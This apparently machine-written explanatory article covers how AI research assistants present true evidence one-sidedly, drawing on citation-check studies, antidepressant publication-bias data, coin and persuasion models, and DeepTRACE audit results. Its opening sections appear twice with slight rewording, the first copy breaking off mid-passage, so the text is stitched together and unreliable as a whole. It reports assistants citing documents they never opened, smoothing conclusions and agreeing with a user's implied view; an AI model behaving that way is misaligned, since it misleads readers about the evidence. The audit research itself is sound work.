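# Auditing AI research assistants for selective presentation of true evidence

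## What does it mean for an AI summary to be accurate but one-sided?

An AI research assistant is a language-model system that searches for sources on a question and writes a summary with citations. A summary in which every sentence is true can still mislead if it leaves out findings that support the opposite conclusion. Selective presentation means choosing accurate findings that together support a conclusion more strongly than all the available evidence does. It is older than language models, and most of the methods for detecting it come from evidence synthesis, the field of finding, judging and combining all the studies on a question.

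*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) gives an example from a real AI report on which of two ways of building image models looked more promising. One treats a picture as a string of discrete tokens, much as a language model treats text. The other uses Stable Diffusion, which produces a picture by removing noise step by step. The report concluded that tokens looked more promising, and two of the papers it cited support that. In one of them, human raters preferred the token model Emu3 to SDXL, a Stable Diffusion model. But the same paper has a table in which SDXL beats Emu3 on another test, GenEval, and there is evidence elsewhere in the cited papers that diffusion or hybrid designs are competitive. A reader who checked only the supporting passages would find nothing wrong, but after reading the cited papers in full would accept the conclusion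 only with conditions.

### Three properties of a cited summary

A reader can rely on an AI summary only if its sources exist, each source supports the sentence that cites it, and the cited sources, as a set, represent the evidence. Fu and Schneider make the same distinctions in *Engineering the Reproducible Literature Review Section for Scholarly Publications and Grant Applications*, where they treat fabricated references, misquotation and cherry-picked literature as different problems.

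Citation checks cover the first two. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) built a typical one in *Cited but Not Verified*. Their software pairs each claim in a report with the page it cites, then tests whether the link works, whether the page is on the right topic and whether the facts match. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) has a finer list of errors, including altered numbers, reversed findings, over-generalisation and partial evidence. All of these are mismatches between a sentence and its own source, and the list has no category for a study that should have been included but wasn't. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which deals with clinical claims, instructs the checking model to use only the quotation that the claim cites. That rule is sensible for checking support, but it prevents the model from detecting omissions.

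People who check AI summaries by hand also tend to check the accuracy of individual references. *Semi-automated, evidence-based workflow for selection of reference chemicals* used an AI deep-research tool to gather human and animal evidence on each chemical, then sampled at least two references of each kind. For each reference, it checked that the citation existed, that it concerned the right chemical and that the summary reported the outcome accurately. If the first two references agreed on the outcome, it checked no more. A one-sided selection would also supply two references that agree, so this check could miss it.

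Citation checks are still useful, because the second property often fails. The commercial models that Onweller and colleagues tested passed the fact check on only 39 to 77% of citations. But a system that scored 100% could still have picked its sources badly. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) object in *DeepFact* that citation checking conflates support from a text with support from scientific consensus, and misses cases where the source is itself outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. They propose checking each claim against the wider literature. This gets closer to the third property, but it still judges claims one at a time and doesn't measure how one-sided the whole set is.

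### The terms an audit needs

*The PRISMA 2020 statement*, a reporting guideline for systematic reviews, defines a systematic review as a review that uses explicit, systematic methods to collate and synthesise the findings of studies on a clearly formulated question. Reviewers decide in advance where to search and which studies are eligible, usually based on population, intervention, comparison and outcome. Many systematic reviews include a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the studies' numerical results into one estimate.

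Two numbers from each study go into it. The effect size is how much difference the treatment made, often on a scale common to all the studies. Hedges' *g*, for instance, is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores within the groups, so a *g* of 0.5 means half a standard deviation. The standard error expresses how far that estimate would typically stray if researchers repeated the study with new participants. Small studies have large standard errors. The simplest kind of meta-analysis is a weighted average,

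pooled effect = Σ(wᵢ × effectᵢ) / Σwᵢ, with wᵢ = 1 / (standard errorᵢ)²,

which gives a study with a standard error of 0.05 twenty-five times the weight of one at 0.25. When the true effect differs from place to place, analysts add an estimate of that variation to each squared standard error before inverting it, and the weights become more equal.

To judge whether a summary is one-sided, an auditor also needs a baseline to compare it with. That baseline is the candidate pool, the full set of eligible studies or documents that the summary could have used, fixed by stated rules before the audit. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) score each document in the pool from −1 to +1 for its evidence direction, meaning which side of the claim it supports and how strongly. They then compare the average score for the whole pool with the average for the documents that an assistant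 actually read. They treat the pool average as a target for that pool only, not as a claim about the entire web or the right answer to the question. If the literature was already filtered before anyone drew up the pool, the pool will reflect that filtering.

### Where evidence drops out

Evidence can go missing at five stages: publication, retrieval, opening, citing and emphasis. Publication happens before an assistant starts work. In *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, de Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018) measured how much human authors and journals can distort the evidence by themselves. They followed 105 antidepressant trials from the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to the citation counts. Companies must register with the FDA every trial they intend to use for a drug's approval, so the agency has the results whether or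 not anyone publishes them. Few fields have such a complete record of the evidence that could be cited.

The FDA considered 53 of the trials positive and 52 negative or questionable. All but one of the positive trials were published in journals, compared with 25 of the others. Ten of those 25 appeared positive in print because the articles omitted unfavourable outcomes or swapped the primary outcome, the trial's main test, with a secondary one that had come out better. Five of the remaining 15 articles still concluded in their abstracts that the drug worked. This is spin, meaning wording or emphasis that makes a result look more favourable than the data warrant. One such article reported a non-significant primary result (*p* = 0.10) but claimed an effect "significantly more marked" than placebo's. Five more had milder spin, and one had no abstract but reported a "trend for efficacy" in its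 discussion.

| What a reader can see | Trials | Negative or questionable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA files | 105 | 52 | 50% |
| Published trials, as the FDA judged them | 77 | 25 | 32% |
| Published trials, as the articles report them | 77 | 15 | 19% |
| Published trials with an unambiguously negative report | 77 | 4 | 5% |

Among the remaining trials, positive ones were cited 92 times on average and negative ones 32 times. Part of that gap may be due to the journals, since the positive trials appeared in ones with a higher median impact factor (3.5 against 2.4).

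Suppose an assistant read all 77 published trials and accurately reported each article's conclusion. By these counts, it would describe about 67 of them, or 87%, as favourable, although the FDA found clearly positive results in half of the trials of these drugs. A citation check would find no errors. The drugs are effective, as de Vries and colleagues say, but the literature makes them look better than they are. *Reporting bias in medical research* reports that, for an earlier set of 74 of these trials, the effect was 32% larger in the publications than in the FDA's data.

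Publication has since improved but is still biased toward positive results. All 25 of the cohort's trials that finished in 2004 or later were published, including nine negative ones. But Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) found in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* that, for newer antidepressants, the published conclusion agreed with the FDA's for all 15 positive trials and for 7 of the 15 negative ones.

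The other four stages happen inside the assistant. In the outline given by *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a retrieval system fetches documents that seem relevant to the user's query, the system combines the query and documents in a prompt, and a language model writes a long answer with a citation attached to each supported statement. A deep research agent plans and runs many searches by itself, and what it finds early affects what it looks for next. Xiao and colleagues describe how an early supporting document can lead the agent to make similar queries, open more supporting results, and stop before it reaches the counterevidence.

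AI tools can miss many relevant articles even when the topic isn't contentious. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) asked five AI tools to find articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that brings storms to western Europe. An earlier systematic search had found 102. The best tool, the coding agent Codex, found 42, and all five together found 57. With a university library login, Codex found 82. Without the login, another agent, Claude Code, found none of the 11 articles from the American Meteorological Society's journals because the society's website blocked its automated requests, although those articles are free to read a year after publication. The tools found 78% of the articles from 2020 onward but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. These results don't show whether the missing articles had different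 findings. Low recall (the share of relevant studies that a search finds) leads to selective presentation only if the findings of hard-to-reach studies differ from those of easy-to-reach ones, as they might well on a question where opinion has shifted over thirty years.

An assistant may also cite documents it has not opened. Singha Roy and colleagues examined the activity records of two assistants and found that GPT Luna 5.6 had opened 95 of the 496 documents it cited (19%) and Claude Sonnet 5 had opened 34 of 1,458 (2%). For the rest, Luna had worked from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters. A snippet is unlikely to include the paragraph that qualifies a paper's result.

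The loss at the citing stage is the one I would least have expected from a machine that doesn't get tired.

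## What does it mean for an AI summary to be accurate but one-sided?

An AI research assistant is a language-model system that searches for sources on a question and writes a summary with citations. Even if every sentence in the summary is true, it can mislead by leaving out findings that point the other way. Selective presentation means reporting only accurate findings, chosen to support a conclusion more strongly than the available evidence as a whole does. The practice is older than language models, and most methods for detecting it come from evidence synthesis, the field of finding, judging and combining all the studies on a question.

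*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) gives an example from a real AI report on which of two ways of building image models looked more promising. One treats a picture as a string of discrete tokens, much as a language model treats text. The other uses Stable Diffusion, which produces a picture by removing noise step by step. The report concluded that tokens looked more promising, and two of the papers it cited support that. In one of them, human raters preferred the token model Emu3 to SDXL, a Stable Diffusion model. But the same paper has a table in which SDXL beats Emu3 on another test, GenEval, and other evidence in the cited papers suggests that diffusion or hybrid designs are competitive. A reader who checked only the supporting passages would find nothing wrong, even though the full papers justify the conclusion only with conditions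 attached.

### Three properties of a cited summary

A reader can rely on a summary like this only if each cited source exists, each source supports the sentence that cites it, and the sources together represent the evidence. Fu and Schneider distinguish these conditions in the same way in *Engineering the Reproducible Literature Review Section for Scholarly Publications and Grant Applications*, where they treat fabricated references, misquotation and cherry-picked literature as different problems.

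Citation checks cover the first two. In a typical check, described in *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), software pairs each claim in a report with the page it cites, then tests whether the link works, whether the page is on the right topic and whether the facts match. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) has a finer list of errors, including altered numbers, reversed findings, over-generalisation and partial evidence. These are all mismatches between a sentence and its source, and there is no category for a study that should have been included but wasn't. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which deals with clinical claims, instructs the checking model to use only the quotation that the claim cites. That rule is sensible for checking support, but it prevents the model from detecting omissions.

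People who check AI summaries by hand also tend to check whether individual references are reported accurately, not whether the selection is balanced. *Semi-automated, evidence-based workflow for selection of reference chemicals* used an AI deep-research tool to gather human and animal evidence on each chemical. The researchers then sampled at least two references of each kind and confirmed that the citation existed, that it concerned the right chemical and that the summary reported the outcome accurately. If the first two references agreed on the outcome, they looked no further, even though a one-sided selection would also supply two references that agree.

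Citation checks are still worth running because the second property often fails. The commercial models that Onweller and colleagues tested passed the fact check on only 39 to 77% of citations. But a system that scored 100% could still have picked its sources badly. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) object that citation checking conflates support from a text with support from scientific consensus, and misses cases where the source is itself outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. Their remedy is to check each claim against the wider literature. This comes closer to testing the third property, but it still judges claims one at a time and doesn't measure how far the whole set leans.

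### The terms an audit needs

*The PRISMA 2020 statement*, a reporting guideline for systematic reviews, defines a systematic review as one that uses explicit, systematic methods to collate and synthesise the studies on a clearly formulated question. Reviewers decide in advance where they will search and which studies are eligible, usually based on population, intervention, comparison and outcome. Many systematic reviews include a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the studies' numerical results into one estimate.

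Two numbers from each study go into it. The effect size is how much difference the treatment made, often on a scale common to all the studies. Hedges' *g*, for instance, is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores within the groups, so a *g* of 0.5 means half a standard deviation. The standard error expresses how far that estimate would typically stray if researchers repeated the study with new participants. Small studies have large standard errors. The simplest kind of meta-analysis is a weighted average,

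pooled effect = Σ(wᵢ × effectᵢ) / Σwᵢ, with wᵢ = 1 / (standard errorᵢ)²,

which gives a study with a standard error of 0.05 twenty-five times the weight of one at 0.25. When the true effect differs from place to place, analysts add an estimate of that variation to each squared standard error before inverting it, and the weights become more equal.

To judge whether a summary is one-sided, an auditor also needs a baseline to compare it with. This baseline comes from the candidate pool, the full set of eligible studies or documents that the summary could have used, which the auditor fixes beforehand by stated rules. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) score each document in the pool from −1 to +1 for its evidence direction, meaning which side of the claim it supports and how strongly. They then compare the average for the whole pool with the average for the documents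 that an assistant actually read. They describe the pool average as a target for that pool, not a claim about the entire web or the right answer to the question. The pool will also reflect any filtering of the literature that happened before it was drawn up.

### Where evidence drops out

Evidence can go missing at five stages: publication, retrieval, opening, citing and emphasis. Publication happens before an assistant starts work, and *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* (de Vries, Roest and colleagues, 2018) measured how much evidence human authors and journals can leave out by themselves. It followed 105 antidepressant trials from the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to their citation counts. Companies must register with the FDA every trial they intend to use for a drug's approval, so the agency has the results whether or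 not anyone publishes them, and few fields have such a complete record of the evidence that could be cited.

The FDA considered 53 of the trials positive and 52 negative or questionable. All but one of the positive trials were published in a journal, compared with 25 of the others. Ten of those 25 were presented as positive because the articles omitted unfavourable outcomes or swapped the primary outcome, the trial's main test, with a secondary one that had come out better. In five of the remaining 15, the authors concluded in the abstract that the drug worked anyway. This is called spin, which is wording or emphasis that makes a result look more favourable than the data warrant. One of these five articles reported a non-significant primary result (*p* = 0.10) but still claimed an effect "significantly more marked" than placebo's. Five more had milder spin, and one had no abstract but mentioned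 a "trend for efficacy" in its discussion.

| What a reader can see | Trials | Negative or questionable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA files | 105 | 52 | 50% |
| Published trials, as the FDA judged them | 77 | 25 | 32% |
| Published trials, as the articles report them | 77 | 15 | 19% |
| Published trials with an unambiguously negative report | 77 | 4 | 5% |

Of the trials that remained, the positive ones were also cited more often, 92 times on average compared with 32 for the negative ones. Part of that gap may be because the positive trials appeared in journals with a higher median impact factor (3.5 compared with 2.4).

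Suppose an assistant read all 77 published trials and relayed each article's conclusion faithfully. By these counts, it would describe about 67 of them, or 87%, as favourable, although the FDA found clearly positive results in half of these drugs' trials. Every summary would pass a citation check. The drugs do work, and de Vries and colleagues call them effective, but the literature makes them look better than they are. *Reporting bias in medical research* reports that, for the 74 older trials in the set, the effect was 32% larger in the publications than in the FDA's data.

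Publication has improved since. All 25 trials in the cohort that finished in 2004 or later were published, including nine negative ones. But published reports still favor positive results. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) found in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* that, for newer antidepressants, the published conclusion agreed with the FDA's for all 15 positive trials but only 7 of the 15 negative ones.

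The other four stages happen inside the assistant. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a retrieval system fetches documents that seem relevant to the user's query and combines them with the query in a prompt, from which a language model writes a long answer that cites the documents. A deep research agent plans and runs many searches by itself, and its early findings affect what it searches for next. Xiao and colleagues describe how this can go wrong: an early supporting document leads to similar queries, the agent opens more supporting results, and it stops before it reaches the counterevidence.

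AI research tools miss many relevant articles even when the topic isn't contentious. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) asked five AI tools to find the articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that brings storms to western Europe. An earlier systematic search had found 102. The best tool, the coding agent Codex, found 42, and all five together found 57. With a university library login, Codex found 82. Without the login, another agent, Claude Code, found none of the 11 articles from the American Meteorological Society's journals because the society's website blocked its automated requests, even though those articles are free to read a year after publication. The tools also did better on recent work, finding 78% of the articles from 2020 onward and 48% of those from 1995 to 2019.

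These figures don't show which conclusion the missing articles support. Low recall (the share of relevant studies that a search finds) leads to selective presentation only if the studies that are hard to reach have different findings from those that are easy to reach. The findings may well differ on a question where opinion has shifted over thirty years.

Assistants can also cite documents they haven't opened. Singha Roy and colleagues examined the activity records of two assistants and found that GPT Luna 5.6 had opened 95 of the 496 documents it cited (19%) and Claude Sonnet 5 had opened 34 of 1,458 (2%). Luna worked almost entirely from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters. A snippet that short is unlikely to include the paragraph that qualifies a document's main result.

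The loss at the citing stage is harder to explain. In *MetaSyn*, Xie, Su and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from published meta-analyses and tested systems on 86 of them. Their best search method retrieved 91.7% of the studies the human reviewers had included, in a pool of 200 candidates. Three language models then wrote reports from the titles, years and abstracts in that pool, but listed only 48 to 51% of the included studies. Irrelevant candidates don't explain the omissions, because GPT-5.4 still listed 48% when it received only the included studies and could list as many as it wanted. Xie and colleagues did not measure whether the results of the omitted studies differed in direction from those of the listed ones, which an audit for selective presentation would need to do.

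The last of these is emphasis. The image-model report is an example, because the papers it cited contained the contrary results. Singha Roy and colleagues call the general pattern smoothing. In one common form, a result from a particular setup is presented as a general conclusion. In another, phrases such as "definitively proves" present a question as settled when the evidence leaves it open. Smoothing closely resembles the spin in the antidepressant abstracts.

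### A pool with a known answer

An invented literature is useful for testing audits because the right answer is known, which is rarely true of real literatures. Suppose 20 studies test a tutoring programme that works better in some places than in others, so the results differ for reasons beyond chance. Four studies have a standard error of 0.05, and another four have each of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25. Within each group of four, the effects are −0.3, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.3, with positive numbers meaning that pupils in the programme did better.

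Ten of the twenty studies favour the programme, but the average effect across all twenty is zero. It stays at zero when the more precise studies are given more weight, because the same four effects occur at every level of precision. The small studies are no more favourable than the large ones, so there is no sign of publication bias. A fair summary would report no average benefit and considerable variation between studies. A summary that cited only the ten favourable studies could describe each of them correctly and still report an average effect of +0.2.

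### Why intent is not part of the definition

That example would be just as one-sided whatever the reason the ten unfavourable studies were missing. Selective presentation does not require anyone to have wanted a particular result. Drug companies have a financial motive to withhold unfavourable trials, but the same biases appear in research on psychotherapy, which has no comparable industry behind it. *Does Publication Bias Inflate the Apparent Efficacy of Psychological Treatment* traced 55 trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health and found that 13 had never led to a publication. In comparisons with control conditions, the published studies gave an effect of 0.52, which fell to 0.39 when the unpublished data were added. De Vries and colleagues found that positive psychotherapy trials were cited nearly twice as often as negative ones, with 111 citations against 58. Authors who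 want to get published, and colleagues who cite the papers they happen to have seen, may be enough to produce these biases.

An AI report can be one-sided for different reasons. A publisher's website may have blocked the search. The user may have asked a leading question. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues tested assistants on such questions and often got one-sided answers, and they note that language models tend to agree with the view a user implies. Singha Roy and colleagues saw more smoothing when the question called for a winner between two options. Or training may have left the model with a preference of its own. The finished report can look the same in each case. Xiao and colleagues point out that readers cannot tell from the report whether the shift came from what the search turned up, which documents the agent chose or when it stopped.

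If the definition of one-sidedness required intent, auditors would have to prove something that the summary's text doesn't contain. They can compare the cited studies with the candidate pool without proving intent. The cause still matters for fixing the problem, because a library login helps if a publisher blocked access but not if the question was leading. To find the cause, the auditor runs a separate experiment, repeating the search with one part changed and the pool held fixed.

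## Why do true findings mislead when someone has chosen them?

A report of a true finding supports a conclusion only if the reader would have been less likely to receive it if the conclusion were false. Selection weakens this support because most false conclusions have some true findings in their favour, and someone who looks for such findings will usually have some to report.

### The coin example

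Davis (2019), in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, describes a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone who never makes a false statement flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads.

Suppose the reporter would have described those three flips whatever they showed. Each head is twice as likely if the coin favours heads, so three heads multiply the odds by 2 × 2 × 2. The listener moves from even odds to 8:1 that the coin favours heads, a probability of 8/9, or about 0.89.

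Now suppose the reporter names every head and never mentions a tail. The other seven flips must have been tails, and each tail halves the odds. The listener should end at odds of 2³/2⁷, or 1:16, a probability of about 0.06. The reporter says the same true things in both cases. Only the rule for choosing what to report has changed, so that rule is part of the evidence.

Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) describes a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The law forbids the arguer to say anything false but doesn't require the whole truth. The arguer points out that the box has a blue stamp, and boxes with diamonds do have blue stamps more often than empty ones. If the listener just adds up such signs, the arguer can lead them to any conclusion, as long as there are enough signs to choose from. Yudkowsky argues that the listener should update both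 on the stamp and on the fact that a speaker with a particular way of choosing facts chose to mention it.

In practice, readers seldom know the rule. Suppose the listener thinks two kinds of reporter are equally likely. One picks three flips at random and reports whatever they show, and the other reports all the heads and nothing else. The table shows how many times each would produce exactly this report in 100,000 runs of ten flips.

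| Reporting rule | If the coin favours heads | If the coin favours tails | Probability that it favours heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three flips picked at random | 246.9 | 30.9 | 0.89 |
| All the heads and nothing else | 13.5 | 216.8 | 0.06 |
| Either rule, equally likely | 130.2 | 123.8 | 0.51 |

The uncertain listener ends up almost exactly where they started. If the reporter was in fact impartial, good evidence has gone to waste.

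Trusting the reporter is even riskier. Davis imagines a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. Ten thousand flips would still produce about 100 tails, and someone could report only those to persuade a trusting listener that the coin nearly always lands tails. A large research literature can likewise contain enough true findings to support a false conclusion.

### Why silence isn't a reliable warning

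In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under certain conditions, a self-interested speaker will reveal everything. Imagine sellers whose products range evenly in quality from 0 to 100, each of whom can prove the quality at no cost. If they all kept quiet, buyers would assume an average of 50, so every seller above 50 would do better by offering proof. The average among the silent sellers would then be 25, so those above 25 would have a reason to speak. This process, called unravelling, continues until buyers assume that any silent seller has the worst possible product.

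*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a salesman with several pieces of data about a product, any of which he can withhold but not misreport. If communication is free and the buyer can detect any withholding, the buyer assumes that any missing data is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

The antidepressant trials described earlier show how useful this kind of suspicion can be. A reader who had the FDA's list and assumed that all 28 unpublished trials had unfavorable results would have been right about 27 of them. But that reader would have known how many trials there were and which result the companies wanted.

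Someone reading an AI summary usually doesn't know what evidence the assistant found or which conclusion, if any, it favours. If the summary mentions no unfavourable studies, the assistant may have found some and left them out, it may have failed to retrieve them, or there may be none. And a reader who doesn't know which conclusion the assistant favours can't tell in which direction to correct. An omission isn't suspicious in itself, because every summary of a large literature leaves out most of it for lack of space.

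Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) studied this last problem separately in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*. In their model, a sender holds N pieces of evidence and can show a receiver at most K of them. The sender wants the receiver to believe the good news whether or not it is true. In one equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side gains by abandoning), the sender shows the K most favourable pieces and the receiver discounts them accordingly. As N grows with K fixed, the sender can almost always find K excellent pieces, so in the limit the message carries no information.

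They tested the model on 414 students. The computer chose a red or yellow urn with equal probability and drew N balls from it, each marked A, B, C or D. In red urns, 45% of the balls were marked A, compared with 10% in yellow urns. A sender saw the urn's colour and all the drawn balls, then chose which balls to show a receiver. The receiver estimated how likely the urn was to be red and earned more for a more accurate estimate, while the sender earned more for a higher one.

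When the sender had only one ball and showed an A, receivers put the probability of red at 0.82 on average, which is almost exactly right. When the sender had picked the A from 50 balls, the average guess fell to 0.64. If every sender showed their best ball, the right answer would be about 0.50, because 50 balls from a yellow urn would also include an A more than 99% of the time. Some students held back balls that would have misled the receiver, so a somewhat higher guess was reasonable. But Farina and colleagues calculated how an ideal receiver would have responded to what these senders actually did, and the real receivers' guesses were still too high. For one-ball messages of the same quality, receivers lowered their guesses by about 17 percentage points when the number of available balls rose from one to 50, but they should have lowered them by about 26.

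These receivers knew N, K and the sender's incentives, and they had played 15 practice-like rounds before the rounds analyzed. A reader of an AI summary has none of these advantages. Farina and colleagues note that in many real settings the sender knows N and the receiver doesn't.

The experiment also suggests that requiring assistants to cite more studies may not help much. Senders with 10 or 50 balls showed at least 95% of the number allowed, so requiring them to show the maximum would have changed little. The distortion came from which balls they picked, and a long reference list is similarly weak evidence that an assistant chose its studies fairly.

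Readers' uncertainty can also hurt the sender. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) consider a sender who publicly commits to one experiment but can privately run more and reveal only some of the results. If the receiver is unsure enough how many extra experiments were possible, and the sender could gain by hiding results, the sender does worse than one who could commit to a plan and be believed. The developer of an honest assistant may therefore have its own reasons to want an outside check.

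### How true results can produce a false belief

The coin example has one reporter and one listener, but real readers usually have several sources, which might correct one another. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses a computer simulation to find out when they do.

In 1954 the US tobacco industry's research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable research on smoking and questioned the rest. The industry also funded its own studies, but it was cheaper to pass on suitable results that independent scientists had already produced, as the pamphlet did.

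In the simulation, scientists compare two treatments. Treatment A is known to work half the time. B works slightly more often, say 55% of the time, but the scientists don't know whether it is slightly better or worse than A. Each round, those who currently favour B test it on a fixed number of cases, share the results with their contacts and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Policy makers start out sceptical of B and run no tests themselves, but they listen to some of the scientists.

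A propagandist then sees every scientist's results and sends the policy makers only those in which B happened to do badly. Nobody falsifies or suppresses any results. Under many settings, the scientists converge on the truth while the policy makers still become nearly certain of the opposite.

The propagandist relies on chance variation between studies. With 10 cases per study and a true success rate of 55%, B will succeed less than half the time in about 26% of studies. Twenty scientists testing B would produce about five such studies per round. With 100 cases per study the share falls to about 13%, and with 1,000 it is below 0.1%, which leaves the propagandist with almost nothing to send.

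Weatherall and colleagues describe the outcome as a tug of war. On average, a policy maker's belief in B changes each round according to

new belief = Yₚ × Yₛ × old belief,

where Yₛ, the scientists' pull, is always above 1 and Yₚ, the propagandist's pull, is always below 1. If their product is below 1, belief in the truth declines, and a longer scientific debate makes things worse because it gives the propagandist more time.

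Selective sharing works best when the difference between the treatments is small, the studies are small, many scientists work on the question and each policy maker hears from few of them. If a policy maker still listens to the same few scientists, adding more scientists mostly gives the propagandist more misleading results to choose from. Someone who reads an AI-written policy brief and none of the underlying studies is in a worse position than the policy makers in these simulations, who all heard from at least one scientist directly.

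The simulation does not model careful readers well. Its policy makers update correctly on each result but treat the propagandist's results like anyone else's, the same mistake that leads the trusting listener to 0.89 in the coin example. In the main version, they can also count a study twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. Removing the double counting weakened the propagandist but did not change the overall pattern. Weatherall and colleagues present the model as support for the historical evidence about tobacco, which it can't replace. The model shows that readers can be led to the wrong conclusion by the sample of studies they see, even when the scientific record is sound.

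Weatherall and colleagues also modelled a journalist with no agenda, who was the policy makers' only source and shared one result for each side every round. Policy makers still moved towards the truth, because the results favouring B were stronger on average, but often much more slowly than when the journalist shared two random results or shared everything. Compared with those approaches, this kind of balance never improved their beliefs. An AI assistant that always gives both sides equal space could have the same effect when the evidence is lopsided, so an audit should compare its summary with the candidate pool, not with an even split. The researchers add that people who write literature reviews can unintentionally mislead in a similar way, because their existing beliefs affect which studies seem worth including.

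### Can a careful reader correct for the filter?

Readers might be able to allow for selection when they judge the evidence. Psychologists call monitoring a speaker's reliability and motives epistemic vigilance. In *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, Fang, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) modelled two kinds of listener. The credulous listener assumes that the speaker is trying to inform, so it learns quickly from helpful speakers, but persuaders can easily mislead it. The vigilant listener allows for a possible agenda. It gets closer to the truth even when the speaker only wants to persuade, but takes longer.

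The vigilant listener considers what else the speaker could have said. In one of Fang and colleagues' examples, an investigator with drug-company funding truthfully reports that some patients improved. The investigator would presumably have said so if most had improved, so the listener infers that most did not. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, used similar reasoning to explain why weak evidence in favour of a claim can backfire. If a motivated speaker offers only weak evidence, they probably have nothing stronger.

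Both inferences require some idea of what the speaker wants, and people use such information when they have it. *Under the Influence (2026)*, in a review of work on human vigilance, cites a finding that people consider scientific research less credible when they learn it was privately funded. It also cites a later result by Fang and others that listeners fail to guard against speakers who exploit the inferences listeners normally make. An AI summary has no funding statement that would explain why it left a study out.

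Abram Demski raised a more basic objection in a 2020 LessWrong post, *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*. The forum's topic page, *Filtered Evidence*, defines the term as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. To update properly on a statement and on the fact that someone made it, a listener has to know why the speaker made it. In the worst case, that could mean knowing everything the speaker will ever say. Demski argues that this may be impossible for any feasible reasoner, even one whose hypotheses include a perfect model of the speaker.

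This result about idealised reasoners doesn't rule out useful approximations. The listener who knows that a reporter names only heads doesn't need to model the reporter's mind. But *The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news* (RationalDino, 2023), a reply to Demski, describes a case closer to everyday experience, in which two camps report filtered versions of the same facts and the reader doesn't know how reliable each source is. Whichever camp persuades the reader will also seem to have the more believable sources. Reading more from both camps may not show the reader which is right, because the reader's judgment of the sources depends on the conclusion those sources are supposed to establish.

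Rejecting all filtered evidence would also be a mistake, because the blue stamp is still evidence about the box. Yudkowsky warns that "it was filtered" can become an excuse for ignoring any unwelcome argument. A reader who already knows the strongest points on the other side can take such evidence more or less at face value. Suspicion matters most when someone first encounters a question and hears only one side, which is also when they are likely to ask an AI assistant for a summary.

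### What an audit has to tell the reader

The more practical remedy is to find out how the evidence was filtered and tell the reader. Davis argues that if people who avoid certain facts for fear of social punishment can let their audience know what they are leaving out, the audience can correct for it, so "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind". A summary labelled as the case for one side is less misleading than the same text labelled as a review of the evidence.

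Knowing the reporter's selection rule isn't enough, though. Suppose the listener knows that the reporter names only heads but doesn't know how many flips there were. Three heads from three flips give odds of 8:1 that the coin favours heads. Three from six leave the odds even, and three from ten give 1:16. An auditor therefore has to establish both how the assistant chose its evidence and how much was available. Search logs can help to estimate how much was available.

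Warning readers that the selection leaned one way may also not be enough, because the students in Farina and colleagues' experiment knew about the selection and still corrected too little for it. It would be safer to make the correction for the reader, which for the invented tutoring literature would mean reporting the average of all twenty eligible studies next to the average of the ten cited ones.

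## How one-sided are AI research assistants in practice?

In August 2025, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used DeepTRACE, their automated audit of AI search tools, to test five deep research agents on debate questions. The agents gave one-sided answers to between 55% and 95% of the questions. These figures are not rates of selective presentation, because DeepTRACE counts an answer as one-sided even when the evidence is one-sided too.

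### How DeepTRACE scores an answer

The audit grew out of an earlier study in which users identified 16 common failures of AI search tools. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues collected 168 debate questions from ProCon, a nonpartisan website that presents arguments on contested issues, and 135 questions from experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine. The debate questions lean towards one answer, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" Browser scripts entered all 303 questions into nine public systems and saved the answers.

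A language model, usually GPT-5, then split each answer into statements. For debate questions, it labelled each statement as agreeing with the slant of the question, disagreeing with it, or neutral. An answer counts as one-sided unless it has at least one statement that agrees and at least one that disagrees. The model also rated how confident the answer sounded, from 1 to 5, and checked statements against the full text of the listed sources, about 80,000 checks in all. The eight measures come from these labels. The table gives the results for the deep research agents, in per cent.

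| Measure | What it counts | GPT-5 | You.com | Perplexity | Gemini | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided answers | Debate answers without statements on both sides | 55 | 63 | 63 | 80 | 95 |
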